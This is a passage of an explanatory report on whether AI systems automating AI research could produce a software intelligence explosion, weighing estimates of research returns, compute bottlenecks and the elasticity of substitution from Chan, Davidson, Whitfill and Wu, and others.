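*Z* is the compute available to run AI researchers, *ν* is how much research each unit of it does, and *X* is the resulting number of researcher-equivalents. If *L* is the number of human researchers, total research capacity cannot exceed *L* + *X*, however many kinds of research AI learns to do. A company with 1,000 human researchers and enough compute for 2,000 AI researchers has the capacity of at most 3,000 researchers. If its AI learns to do new research tasks but needs as much compute to run as before, the same 2,000 AI researchers are spread over more work. METR includes inference compute among the bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, though it doesn't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

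### A tenth of the staff

A huge workforce matters only if more researchers mean faster progress. Chan and colleagues argue that they do, because progress would probably slow dramatically if AI companies had a tenth as many researchers, or if their researchers worked at a tenth of the speed. So researchers' work must be one of the limits on progress now.

This is a good argument that losing researchers would slow progress, but a weaker one that adding them would speed it up as much. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, each of whom tests one idea a month, and just enough chips for 1,000 tests a month. With 100 researchers it would test 100 ideas a month, but with 10,000 it would still test only 1,000. The additional researchers could help by choosing better ideas or designing tests that need fewer chips, but the gain wouldn't necessarily be tenfold.

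Hyperdimensional considers what might happen with ten times as many researchers. Yearly gains in algorithmic efficiency might be ten times as large, twice as large, or only a fifth larger, because people may already be finding most of the practical gains. Large teams also duplicate work, and after each discovery the remaining ones are harder to make.

### Whether numbers can make up for talent

So far every researcher has counted equally. Economists' standard model of research also treats researchers as interchangeable, so someone a hundredth as productive as the best researcher counts as a hundredth of that person. Tadepalli finds this implausible because it implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Likewise, twenty million average AI researchers might never come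 up with what one outstanding researcher would.

How much a larger workforce helps depends on how easy good ideas are to recognise. Suppose an ordinary researcher has one chance in 100,000 of proposing a particular breakthrough in a given year. A million such researchers would propose it about ten times. The company can test every proposal if testing one is as easy as checking whether code runs faster. But if each test takes a large training run, the company can try only a few of the million proposals, and picking the right ones takes judgement that its workforce lacks. Copies of one model would probably also think alike, so a million of them would make far fewer than a million independent attempts.

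A workforce of average ability could therefore do most of the coding, experiments and analysis, while the best human researchers continued to choose the direction of the research. Hyperdimensional describes a scenario in which a brilliant researcher has an army of automated juniors, who could test that person's ideas far more thoroughly than any human team. Research might go much faster, but the number of brilliant people available to direct it would still limit it, however many juniors the company's chips could run.

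Nobody can copy Radford, but if a company trained one AI system with Radford's ability, every copy would have it. The case for a sudden change is therefore much stronger if "human-level" means the level of the best researchers rather than the average. A workforce of AI systems with average research ability might still lead to that change by helping to build a model as capable as the best researchers.

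Chan and colleagues accept much of the objection. In their calculations, software progress can expand the workforce by letting the same chips run more AI researchers or by making each one more capable. They make the "potentially questionable" assumption that the effective number of researchers increases in direct proportion to gains in capability. They grant that even an extremely large number of mediocre researchers might not be able to replace one genius. If so, the first AI workforce would be weaker than one would expect from its size. They argue that making AI researchers more capable would then expand the workforce by more than they assume.

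Tadepalli's own solution divides research into tasks and separates what AI can do from how cheaply it does it. More copies can do more work on tasks AI has already mastered, but only a more capable model can take on new ones. Within each task, quality and quantity remain interchangeable, so an AI that does a task outstandingly well counts the same as one that does it adequately at a low enough cost. Tadepalli admits the original criticism still applies here, but considers the assumption easier to accept for a single task than for research as a whole. That seems fair for debugging but much less convincing for choosing a research direction, where one very good choice may be worth more than a thousand adequate ones.

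## Whether each gain in AI research pays for the next

A workforce of AI researchers would speed up research as soon as a company put it to work. For progress to keep speeding up, the workforce's discoveries must add to research capacity faster than new discoveries get harder to make. Eth and Davidson illustrate this with an imaginary developer whose chips can run one AI researcher. The researcher writes one paper a month, and after two papers the developer knows enough to run two researchers on the same chips.

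Progress speeds up only if each doubling of the workforce takes less than twice as much work as the one before. Suppose going from 2 researchers to 4 takes 6 papers, and going from 4 to 8 takes 18. If each researcher writes one paper a month, the first doubling takes 3 months and the second takes 4.5. The workforce keeps doubling, but each doubling takes 50% longer than the last. If the doublings instead take 3 papers and then 4.5, the first takes a month and a half and the second takes about five weeks. Progress then speeds up, even though discoveries still get harder to make.

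### The growth equation

Economists have a standard equation for this problem, which Charles Jones proposed in 1995 to explain productivity growth in whole economies. Applied to AI research, and with ^ marking a power, it is

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1 − β) × *E*^λ

*A* is the quality of the software, *E* is the research labour that goes into improving it, and d*A*/d*t* is how fast *A* rises. Dividing both sides by *A* gives the growth rate:

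growth rate of *A* = *E*^λ ÷ *A*^β

The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, then once a company's software has become twice as good, the same staff improve it at half the percentage rate. Tadepalli gives two examples of easy gains that AI developers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data collected from the web, and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

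The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much research speeds up as more people work in parallel. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, use 0.6 for AI research, though they know of no good evidence for any particular value. At 0.6, doubling the staff raises the pace by only about half, because some researchers test the same idea as their colleagues or wait for one another's results.

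Together, β and λ determine how many researchers it takes to keep progress steady. When software quality doubles, *A*^β grows by a factor of 2^β, and the company must multiply its research labour by 2^(β/λ) to compensate. The ratio λ/β is *r*, the returns to research effort, so the company needs 2^(1/*r*) times as many researchers as before. That is twice as many if *r* is 1 and four times as many if *r* is 0.5.

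Once AI systems do all the research, doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers the same chips can run, so *E* = *kA*, where *k* is a constant. Putting this into the growth equation gives

growth rate of *A* = *k*^λ × *A*^(λ − β)

The growth rate rises with *A* if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if *r* is above 1. Each doubling of software quality gives the company twice as many researchers, and it needs 2^(1/*r*) times as many to complete the next doubling in the same time. If *r* is 2, it needs only about 1.4 times as many, so the next doubling takes less time. If *r* is 0.5, it needs four times as many, so the next doubling takes longer. If *r* is exactly 1, software keeps improving at the same percentage rate.

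Human-level research ability lets AI systems supply *E*, but it doesn't determine *r*, which depends on how hard the remaining problems are and how well researchers can divide them up. If *r* were below 1, progress would still slow over time even if AI could cheaply match every researcher at a company.

### How progress would fade

If β = 1 and *r* = 0.83, each doubling of software quality takes about 12% longer than the last. If the first doubling takes four and a half months, the ninth takes nearly a year, and all nine take more than five and a half years, compared with less than three and a half years at a constant pace.

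Progress could still be very fast for a while. Eth and Davidson consider a case in which *r* is 0.7 and software takes a month to double when AI takes over the research. Ignoring duplicated work, they find that the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Counting the first doubling, software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, which they say is in the same range as recent yearly progress from software and hardware combined.

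Their more extreme case starts with a doubling every three days and an *r* of 0.9. At today's pace, the first year's progress would take about five years, the second's about a year and a half, and the third's about one year. People living through the first year might reasonably call it an intelligence explosion, even though progress would be slowing throughout. To tell whether *r* was above 1, observers would therefore have to check whether each doubling took less time than the last, because rapid progress after automation would not prove it.

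### Productivity, chips and chess

The simplest way to estimate *r* is to divide the growth rate of a technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared the two for the American economy and several industries in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). Between 1948 and 2014, American productivity grew by 1.41% a year while research effort grew by 5.15% a year. Assuming no duplicated work, they put β at about 3.1, which makes *r* about 0.32. If AI research had the same *r*, each doubling would take more than four times as long as the last. A first doubling of four and a half months would be followed by one of 19 months and then one of almost seven years.

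Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024) refitted the American data in *Estimating Idea Production* and got an even lower *r* of about 0.25. They also found that the data hardly support any estimate. Productivity and research effort rose so closely together that 66 yearly observations gave only about as much information as three for estimating λ and β separately. They could not statistically rule out that research effort, as Bloom and colleagues measured it, had no effect on productivity.

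Acceleration is possible even if ideas get harder to find, because *r* can be above 1 whenever β is smaller than λ. Eth and Davidson cite an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative research spending on computer hardware halved the cost of computing about seven times. For AI chips between 2006 and 2022, the figure was about five. They warn that both figures may be too high, because some of the savings came from factory workers getting better at their jobs and from larger-scale production.

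The best data on software come from Stockfish, a free chess program whose volunteers propose changes and test them on a shared platform. Erdil and colleagues measured research effort by the number of tests completed each day. They measured progress by converting each gain in playing strength between 2013 and 2024 into the extra computing that would have produced the same gain. Their best fit was λ = 0.39 and β = 0.48, which gives an *r* of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15.

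Dividing the two growth rates would have given 2.4, almost three times as much. This shortcut is reliable only when research effort and technology have both reached steady exponential growth, but it is almost the only method available for most kinds of software.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* puts more weight on chess than on any other field because the chess data are much better, and treats the result as weak evidence against runaway progress. But the chess data count tests, which are experiments that computers run, so they measure compute at least as much as human labour. Improving a chess program may also have little in common with improving a language model.

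### Estimates for AI software

For four other kinds of software, Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of progress over several years. They started with a wide range of possible values for *r*, from 0.03 to 37.5 and centred on 1, and narrowed it using that rate and the number of people publishing in the field.

Some of the averages were rough. One was the two-year doubling time for SAT solvers, which are programs that look for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. It comes from a study's statement that better algorithms had helped at least as much as better hardware, combined with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

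In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) applied the same method to three areas of AI, including language models. The table shows their results alongside the others. The chess range is calculated from the standard error.

| Source | Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.58 to 1.07 | 255 measurements of progress, daily test counts |
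| Erdil and colleagues | Linear programming | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 | One average rate of progress, author counts |
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer vision | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Same |
| Erdil and colleagues | Reinforcement learning | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Same |
| Erdil and colleagues | SAT solvers | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Same |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | One average rate of progress, paper counts |
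| Ho and Whitfill | Reinforcement learning | Between 1.2 and 1.9 | 0.38 to 2.71 | Same |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Same |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software overall | 1 to 4 | Not given | Judgement, from several fields |
| Davidson and Houlden | AI software overall | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 (full range) | Computer vision estimate, adjusted |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the ranges for SAT solvers and language models lie entirely above it. The estimates are also far from independent. Ho and Whitfill reused Erdil and colleagues' method and the same database of publications, while Eth and Davidson and Davidson and Houlden both relied heavily on Erdil and colleagues' figure for computer vision. A flaw in counting publications would affect nearly the whole table.

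Eth and Davidson also estimated *r* for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an *r* of 4, which they say to take with "an especially large grain of salt". They argue that *r* could be up to twice as high if it included techniques that developers apply after the main training run, and perhaps twice as high again if it included gains in what AI systems can do.

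Davidson and Houlden reached their estimate of 1.2 for *r* by adjusting a figure of 1.4 for computer vision. They first doubled it, because more efficient training also lets a company train a more capable model, which they think is worth more than extra copies of the old one. They then raised it to about 4 to include techniques applied after training. They cut it to 3 because compute for experiments would no longer be growing, and to 1.7 because researchers would no longer have ever-larger machines on which to find easy gains. Finally, they cut it to 1.2 because developers will have used up more of the possible improvements by the time AI takes over the research.

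Without the doubling, the same calculation would give about 0.6, so this one judgement determines whether the result is above or below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden based it on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity, which suggested factors of about 1.7 and 2.5.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* without using publications. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. Meanwhile, the compute needed to train a language model of a given ability fell by a factor of about three a year. If compute makes up two-thirds of research input, as they estimate from its share of spending, *r* is about 0.96, half their estimate from publications for the same technology.

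### How quickly progress would accelerate

Whether progress accelerates depends on the ratio of λ to β, and how quickly on the difference between them. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results over the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the last.

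For progress to become ten times as fast, software quality has to double about 8.5 times, which Chan and colleagues round up to nine. They take four and a half months for the first doubling, based on recent gains in training efficiency. The nine doublings then take

4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹) ÷ (1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

By then, a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, though. It means that doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each new researcher made the others more productive. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1, as Tadepalli does, and Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that their value is unrealistic. Their data pin down the ratio of λ to β much better than either exponent. When research effort and software quality both grow steadily, a high λ with a high β fits the data as well as a low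 λ with a low β.

The choice greatly affects the timing. The first three rows below have the same *r*, and the first doubling in every row takes four and a half months.

| λ | β | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 76% | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 1.39 | 82% | 23 months |
| 0.60 | 0.43 | 1.39 | 89% | 37 months |
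| 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 112% | Never |

With a lower λ, *r* also has to stay high for longer. Nine doublings make software about 500 times better, while the 12 in the second row make it about 4,000 times better and the 20 in the third about a million times. Eventually *r* must fall below 1, because there is a limit to what any software can do on a given set of chips, though nobody knows how far away that limit is.

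### Simulating an explosion

Davidson and Houlden allow for this limit in their simulations. They imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 AI systems, each as capable as that researcher and thinking 30 times as fast, while its compute stays fixed. In every run, they choose four numbers at random:

- how much faster software progress becomes when the AI systems start work, from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8
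- the starting value of *r*, from 0.4 to 3.6
- how much room software has to improve, from 6 to 16 successive tenfold gains in efficiency
- *p*, a version of λ that also allows for the role of compute, from 0.15 to 0.6

Each doubling then takes 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1)) times as long as the last, and *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the limit. The table shows how often the simulations produced a given amount of progress in a given time.

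| Progress, at recent rates | Within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years' worth | 18% | 12% |

"Progress" here includes gains from both software and compute, which Davidson and Houlden assume have contributed equally. With compute fixed, three years' worth of progress therefore requires six years' worth of software gains. They compare that much progress to the advance from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, which took three years. They advise readers to trust only the first digit of each percentage.

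At Davidson and Houlden's median values, with *r* at 1.2 and *p* at 0.3, the feedback loop contributes little. Each doubling of software quality takes only about 3% less time than the last, and *r* drops to 1 when software is a sixth of the way to its limit. Most of the gain comes from the initial jump in pace. They assume that software quality, measured by its value to research, has recently doubled every three months. Progress eight times as fast would cut that to 11 days. Even if the pace then stayed constant, the company would make three years' worth of progress in about nine months.

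That makes the size of the initial jump as important as *r*. Davidson and Houlden cite a survey in which five AI researchers said that such a workforce would make overall progress between 2 and 20 times as fast. A simple version of their model gives a factor of 15 for software, but they settled on 8 to be cautious. In that model, having 30 times as many researchers multiplies the pace by only 2.8, while making each researcher 30 times as fast multiplies it by 5.5, because a faster researcher doesn't duplicate anyone's work.

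Ten years' worth of progress in one year is much harder to reach. It requires a high *r* that stays high and a limit more than ten tenfold gains away. Davidson and Houlden think it plausible but unlikely that both conditions hold. To get thirty years' worth in one year, AI would probably have to discover a completely different way of building AI.

### Why *r* could be higher or lower

These estimates use data from years when researchers had more and more compute, so some of the progress attributed to research effort may have come from the extra chips. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, which improves performance much more when developers train with a lot of compute than when they train with little. With a fixed set of chips, *r* would probably be lower.

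In image recognition, Epoch AI found that training efficiency doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which tracked the compute needed to reach one fixed level of performance, found a doubling time of 16 months. Using OpenAI's figure would reduce an *r* of 1.4 to about 0.8. Ho and Whitfill calculate that all their estimates would fall below 1 if two-thirds of research input were compute and compute stopped growing.

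Counting publications also measures labour poorly. Language models use residual connections, which are shortcuts between the layers of a network, and the idea draws heavily on computer vision research. A count of language papers omits that research, but including all computer vision papers would add many that had nothing to do with language models. The error could go either way. Ho and Whitfill think that academic research has grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including more of it would lower the estimated growth in research effort and raise the estimate of *r*. Progress can also attract researchers to a field, in which case some of the growth in effort is a result of progress rather than its cause.

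The derivation also needs inference efficiency, or how little compute AI researchers need to run, but the estimates for computer vision and language models use training efficiency. OpenAI found that the two improved at almost the same rate in image recognition, with doubling times of 15 and 16 months, but Chan and colleagues say that nobody knows how similar the returns are for AI research in general. How many ordinary AI researchers a more capable model is worth is also guesswork, which is why Tadepalli gives separate conditions for efficiency and capability.

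Even the speed of software progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Ho and Whitfill used a factor of three in their calculation for OpenAI. With a factor of ten, the same figures for staff and compute would give an *r* of about 2 instead of 0.96.

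The equation may not hold at such speeds. Jones designed it for economies in which research effort and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but an AI workforce could grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. The equation implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in any period, however short, regardless of how long their experiments take.

Better data would help with some of these problems. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring AI companies to report key figures about their research. They say outsiders would need to know how companies divide their research spending between people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers in order to estimate *r*. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing their progress, which would help separate the effect of compute from that of labour.

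## Whether fixed compute for experiments stops the loop

Research labour is the only input in the growth equation, but AI research also needs chips to run experiments. A company can start another copy of an AI researcher in minutes, but it can't add chips that quickly.

Tom Davidson calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, although he argues against it in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The sceptic he imagines grants that a huge AI workforce would get more out of a company's compute for a while. Once the workforce had made the experiments as efficient as possible, more thinking would add little. Progress would then slow, because each discovery would take more experiments than the last and the company would have no more chips to run them on.

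### The elasticity formula

How serious the problem is depends on how well thought can replace experiments. Economists describe trade-offs like this with a constant-elasticity formula:

*R* = [*a* × *L*^ρ + (1 − *a*) × *K*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*L* is research labour, human and AI together, *K* is experimental compute, and *R* is the research effort they produce. If *L* and *K* both start at 1, *R* also starts at 1, and *a* is labour's share of research spending, provided that companies spend their money efficiently. The exponent ρ (rho) sets the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma):

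σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The higher σ is, the more easily labour can replace compute. Below 1, the scarcer input limits output. To find the limit, keep *K* at 1 and let *L* grow. If ρ is negative, *L*^ρ shrinks towards zero, so *R* approaches

(1 − *a*)^(1/ρ)

Suppose *a* is 0.5. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and the limit is 0.5^(−1), or 2, so even an unlimited supply of researchers could at most double research effort. If σ is 0.83, then ρ is −0.2 and the limit is 0.5^(−5), or 32. If σ is 1 or more, there is no limit.

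The table shows the factor by which research effort would grow on a fixed set of chips when *a* is 0.5. If researchers don't duplicate one another's work, the pace of progress initially rises by the same factor.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 3.0 | 7.7 | 18 | About 1,000 |
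| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 270 | No limit |

The first tenfold increase in labour has a fairly similar effect in most rows, so we can learn little from small changes in the size of a research team about what a million AI researchers would do. The ceilings are also sensitive to *a*, labour's share of research spending. If that share is a third instead of half, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 drops from 32 to about 8.

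Most estimates of σ come from other parts of the economy. Researchers at Epoch AI based their version of the objection on an estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing, and concluded that a software explosion would end before efficiency improved tenfold. Davidson was told that economists' estimates of ρ run from −1.2 to −0.15, which puts σ between about 0.45 and 0.87 and the ceiling between roughly 2 and 100.

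### What a ceiling would do to the loop

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combined the formula with the growth equation. They assumed that better software lets a company run more AI researchers, while its experimental compute stays fixed. In terms of *r*, the returns to research effort, and β, which measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, software progress keeps accelerating under these conditions:

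| σ | Condition |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | *r* is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *r* × *a* is above 1 |
| Below 1 | β is below 0, so ideas get easier to find |

If σ is exactly 1 and labour's share is a half, the loop requires *r* to be above 2, and most central estimates for AI are not that high. If σ is below 1, the loop requires ideas to become easier to find. Whitfill and Wu think this is implausible because human researchers could then have produced an explosion without AI.

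Even if σ is below 1, research can temporarily speed up a lot. Suppose σ is 0.83 and a company suddenly has a thousand times as much research labour. Its research effort grows tenfold, so at first it makes ten months' progress in a month. The pace then falls because adding more AI researchers helps less and less and the remaining problems get harder. The company could still make several years of progress in the first year before fixed compute halted the acceleration.

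### Evidence from four developers

Whitfill and Wu were the first to try to estimate σ for AI research itself. They collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. Suppose researchers' wages double while the price of compute stays the same. If compute can easily replace researchers, a company that wants to keep its costs down will buy much more compute per researcher. If every researcher needs a fixed amount of compute, the ratio won't change. With *w* for the wage and *p* for the price of compute, the constant-elasticity formula implies

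ln(*K*/*L*) = constant + σ × ln(*w*/*p*)

So σ is roughly the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Whitfill and Wu estimated it by fitting this line to their data, allowing for lasting differences between the companies. They assumed that AI did none of the research before 2025.

The estimated σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 after allowing for guesswork in the data. Taken at face value, this estimate implies that labour can replace compute very easily and that a fixed stock of chips would not stop the loop.

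Whitfill and Wu then tried a second model. As the largest models grow, an experiment of a given size may reveal less about them, so researchers may need bigger experiments. The second model therefore replaces *K* with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run:

*E* = *x* × *K*/*T*

*T* is the compute used to train the company's main models. A company whose experimental compute equals its training compute can run one full-sized experiment. The factor *x* accounts for learning from smaller experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the compute is just as informative, *x* is 1,000.

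With this change, the estimate of σ fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when the guesswork is included. The formula doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers produce no extra progress unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

Both results come from the fact that wages made up a shrinking share of research spending. The price of compute fell sharply relative to wages, and companies bought so much more compute that its share of the total rose. In the first model, this means they were replacing labour with cheaper compute. But training runs grew faster than the price of compute fell, so the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. In the second model, companies were therefore spending a growing share of their money on experiments that were becoming more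 expensive, which suggests that their researchers couldn't do without them.

### Choosing between the two models

Whitfill and Wu don't commit themselves to either model. The first needs fewer assumptions about the data. But if it were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, and it changes it drastically. They repeated both estimates in several ways:

| Data or method | σ, first model | σ, second model |
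|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Local wages used to correct for reverse causation | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as similar throughout. The second column fits that description better than the first, where calculating compute prices differently moves σ from well above 1 to slightly below it. The estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out values below 1.

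The second model has a more serious problem. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third as much as they used for training, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. That makes *K*/*T* the same for every company in every year, so the data can't show how companies respond when near-frontier experiments become scarcer, which the model is meant to measure. The estimate depends instead on how the number of employees changed with wages and chip prices, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate "could be badly wrong" if the true ratio changed over time.

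Later evidence suggests that it did change. Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, compared with $1.8 billion on inference. It estimated that the final training runs for OpenAI's released models cost about $500 million, a tenth of the R&D total. The other 90% went on experiments, basic research, unreleased models, and generating text to train on. For the largest final run, GPT-4.5's, Epoch assumed that 40,000 to 100,000 chips ran for three to five and a half months at $1.50 to $3 per chip per hour.

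Final runs also take a small share of R&D compute spending outside OpenAI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, used stock-market filings to make the same estimate for two much smaller Chinese developers. The share was 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so the experiments' share of the actual computing would be somewhat lower than their share of spending.

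OpenAI's ratio of other R&D compute to final runs was therefore about nine to one, whereas Whitfill and Wu had assumed one to three. This error would drop out of the estimate of σ if the true ratio had stayed constant. But Epoch AI finds that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, although OpenAI's R&D compute spending was on course to rise to about $9 billion in 2025. The number of near-frontier experiments OpenAI could run must therefore have increased a good deal in one year.

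The split also shows that a company could free little compute for experiments. If OpenAI had cancelled every final training run in 2024, it would have had only about 11% more compute for experiments. Taking all the compute that served its customers would have added another 40%. AI researchers would also need chips to run, leaving fewer for their experiments. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding tools had grown a hundredfold in six months.

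### Cheaper experiments and larger models

A company with a fixed number of chips can still run more experiments if its algorithms improve. In the Forethought note, Davidson points out that if better algorithms halve the compute needed to train a model of a given ability, the company can run twice as many experiments that train such models. The same progress also increases the number of AI researchers, so the number of experiments grows along with them.

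In the constant-elasticity formula, doubling both inputs doubles *R*, whatever the value of σ. So if the two kinds of efficiency improve at the same rate, the loop accelerates whenever *r* is above 1, just as it would if compute were no constraint. But they may not improve at the same rate, because running an AI researcher uses inference compute, while most experiments involve training. If σ is low, the slower of the two improvements will limit how fast *R* grows.

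The sceptic answers that better algorithms also reduce the compute needed to train the largest models. Suppose a company has enough compute for 900 experiments, each using a hundredth as much as its biggest training run. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the company can run 1,800 experiments with models as capable as the old ones, but its next big model will also be better than the last. If an experiment has to use a hundredth of the new model's training compute to be informative, the company can still run only 900. In Whitfill and Wu's second model, the gain in efficiency cancels out of *K*/*T* for this reason.

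Companies could avoid the problem for a while by keeping their largest model at the same level of ability and training it with less and less compute. They could then run more and more experiments and AI researchers on the same chips. But the researchers wouldn't become more capable, so this would help only as far as more researchers can substitute for better ones.

Davidson objects to the idea that near-frontier experiments are the real limit. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago. If progress depended on them, it should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is good evidence that σ isn't close to zero in the second model, unless researchers have meanwhile become much better at learning from small experiments.

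Davidson's other objection is that researchers may be able to rely on experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's compute. In Whitfill and Wu's terms, *x* would have to keep rising, because a high but constant *x* gives a company more experiments at the start but doesn't affect whether progress keeps accelerating. So AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large models from small ones, not just be good at it.

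### How much more thought could achieve

AI researchers could also get more out of each experiment. Davidson expects them to come up with better ideas, design more informative tests, stop unpromising ones early and remove inefficiencies from every layer of the software. A factory making washing machines would gain much less from such improvements, which is one reason he thinks estimates from manufacturing are too low for AI research.

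Those estimates mostly compare factories or industries in which the ratio of labour to capital differs by a factor of about two. Davidson calls it "truly heroic" to use them to predict what happens when labour grows a thousandfold or more. The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers who guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at their company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times as fast, with no extra compute. Eight guesses are weak evidence, but such a large answer suggests that the researchers didn't see compute as a tight limit.

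Economists also tend to find higher values of σ over longer periods. Davidson draws on Charles Jones's suggestion that this may be because people need time to change how they work. A factory that suddenly has twice as many workers can't do much with them at first, but over the years people invent production methods that use more labour and less machinery. Davidson thinks that fast AI researchers might reorganise their own work in days or weeks. In principle they could even do the arithmetic of an experiment in their heads, so thought can replace compute completely, though this would be absurdly inefficient.

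Some improvements need little compute for experiments. Developers can write better software to help a finished model plan and use tools, or train it on records of its own successful work. The constant-elasticity formula describes a process limited by its weakest part. Davidson replies that AI research is closer to a choice between several routes, and that an explosion needs only one of them to stay open. He ranks this as roughly his most important argument. But the routes may not lead equally far. The easy gains from better tools for today's model may run out long before they add up to years of progress.

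Davidson also doubts that σ is low, because a low value would put a tight ceiling on the speed of software progress. At 0.7, trillions of superintelligent researchers would make software progress only about five times as fast as today. He finds a ceiling below 10 times today's pace implausible and one below 30 times rather hard to believe, which leaves σ between 0.83 and 1. He bases this judgement partly on conversations with AI researchers, and accepts that a sceptic could disagree about the ceiling.

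He argues that within that range, compute would matter little until research labour had grown by a factor of about 100,000. The formula suggests it would matter sooner. If a company with two thousand human researchers had twenty million AI ones, its research labour would grow roughly 10,000-fold. The pace would then rise 15-fold if σ is 0.83 and 100-fold if σ is 1. Both increases would be dramatic, but a company in the first case would be much more vulnerable to ideas getting harder to find.

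Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of a software intelligence explosion under a demanding definition, which requires software alone to produce a gain equivalent to at least 100,000 times as much training compute in under a year. He thinks this is more likely than estimates from manufacturing would suggest.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

All these arguments assume that better algorithms help models of every size by a similar factor. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* and found that the most important advances helped large models far more than small ones.

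An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues took a small modern transformer, replaced its components with older versions one at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most components changed the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The individual gains, including the one from the transformer design itself, multiply to 21.7, but the actual combined gain was only 7.9-fold. Even after adding published estimates for advances they hadn't tested, they could account for less than a hundredfold gain at small scale.

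They then compared transformers with LSTMs, the network design that was standard for language before 2017, at several sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. If the trend holds at larger scales, the factor would be about 77 at the amount of compute typical of notable models in 2017 and several hundred at the amount typical in 2023.

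A second advance worked in a similar way. Until 2022, developers who followed the standard advice made their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. Correcting the balance made little difference to small models but saved a factor of 3.7 at the scale of 2023. Gundlach and colleagues' total for that scale breaks down as follows:

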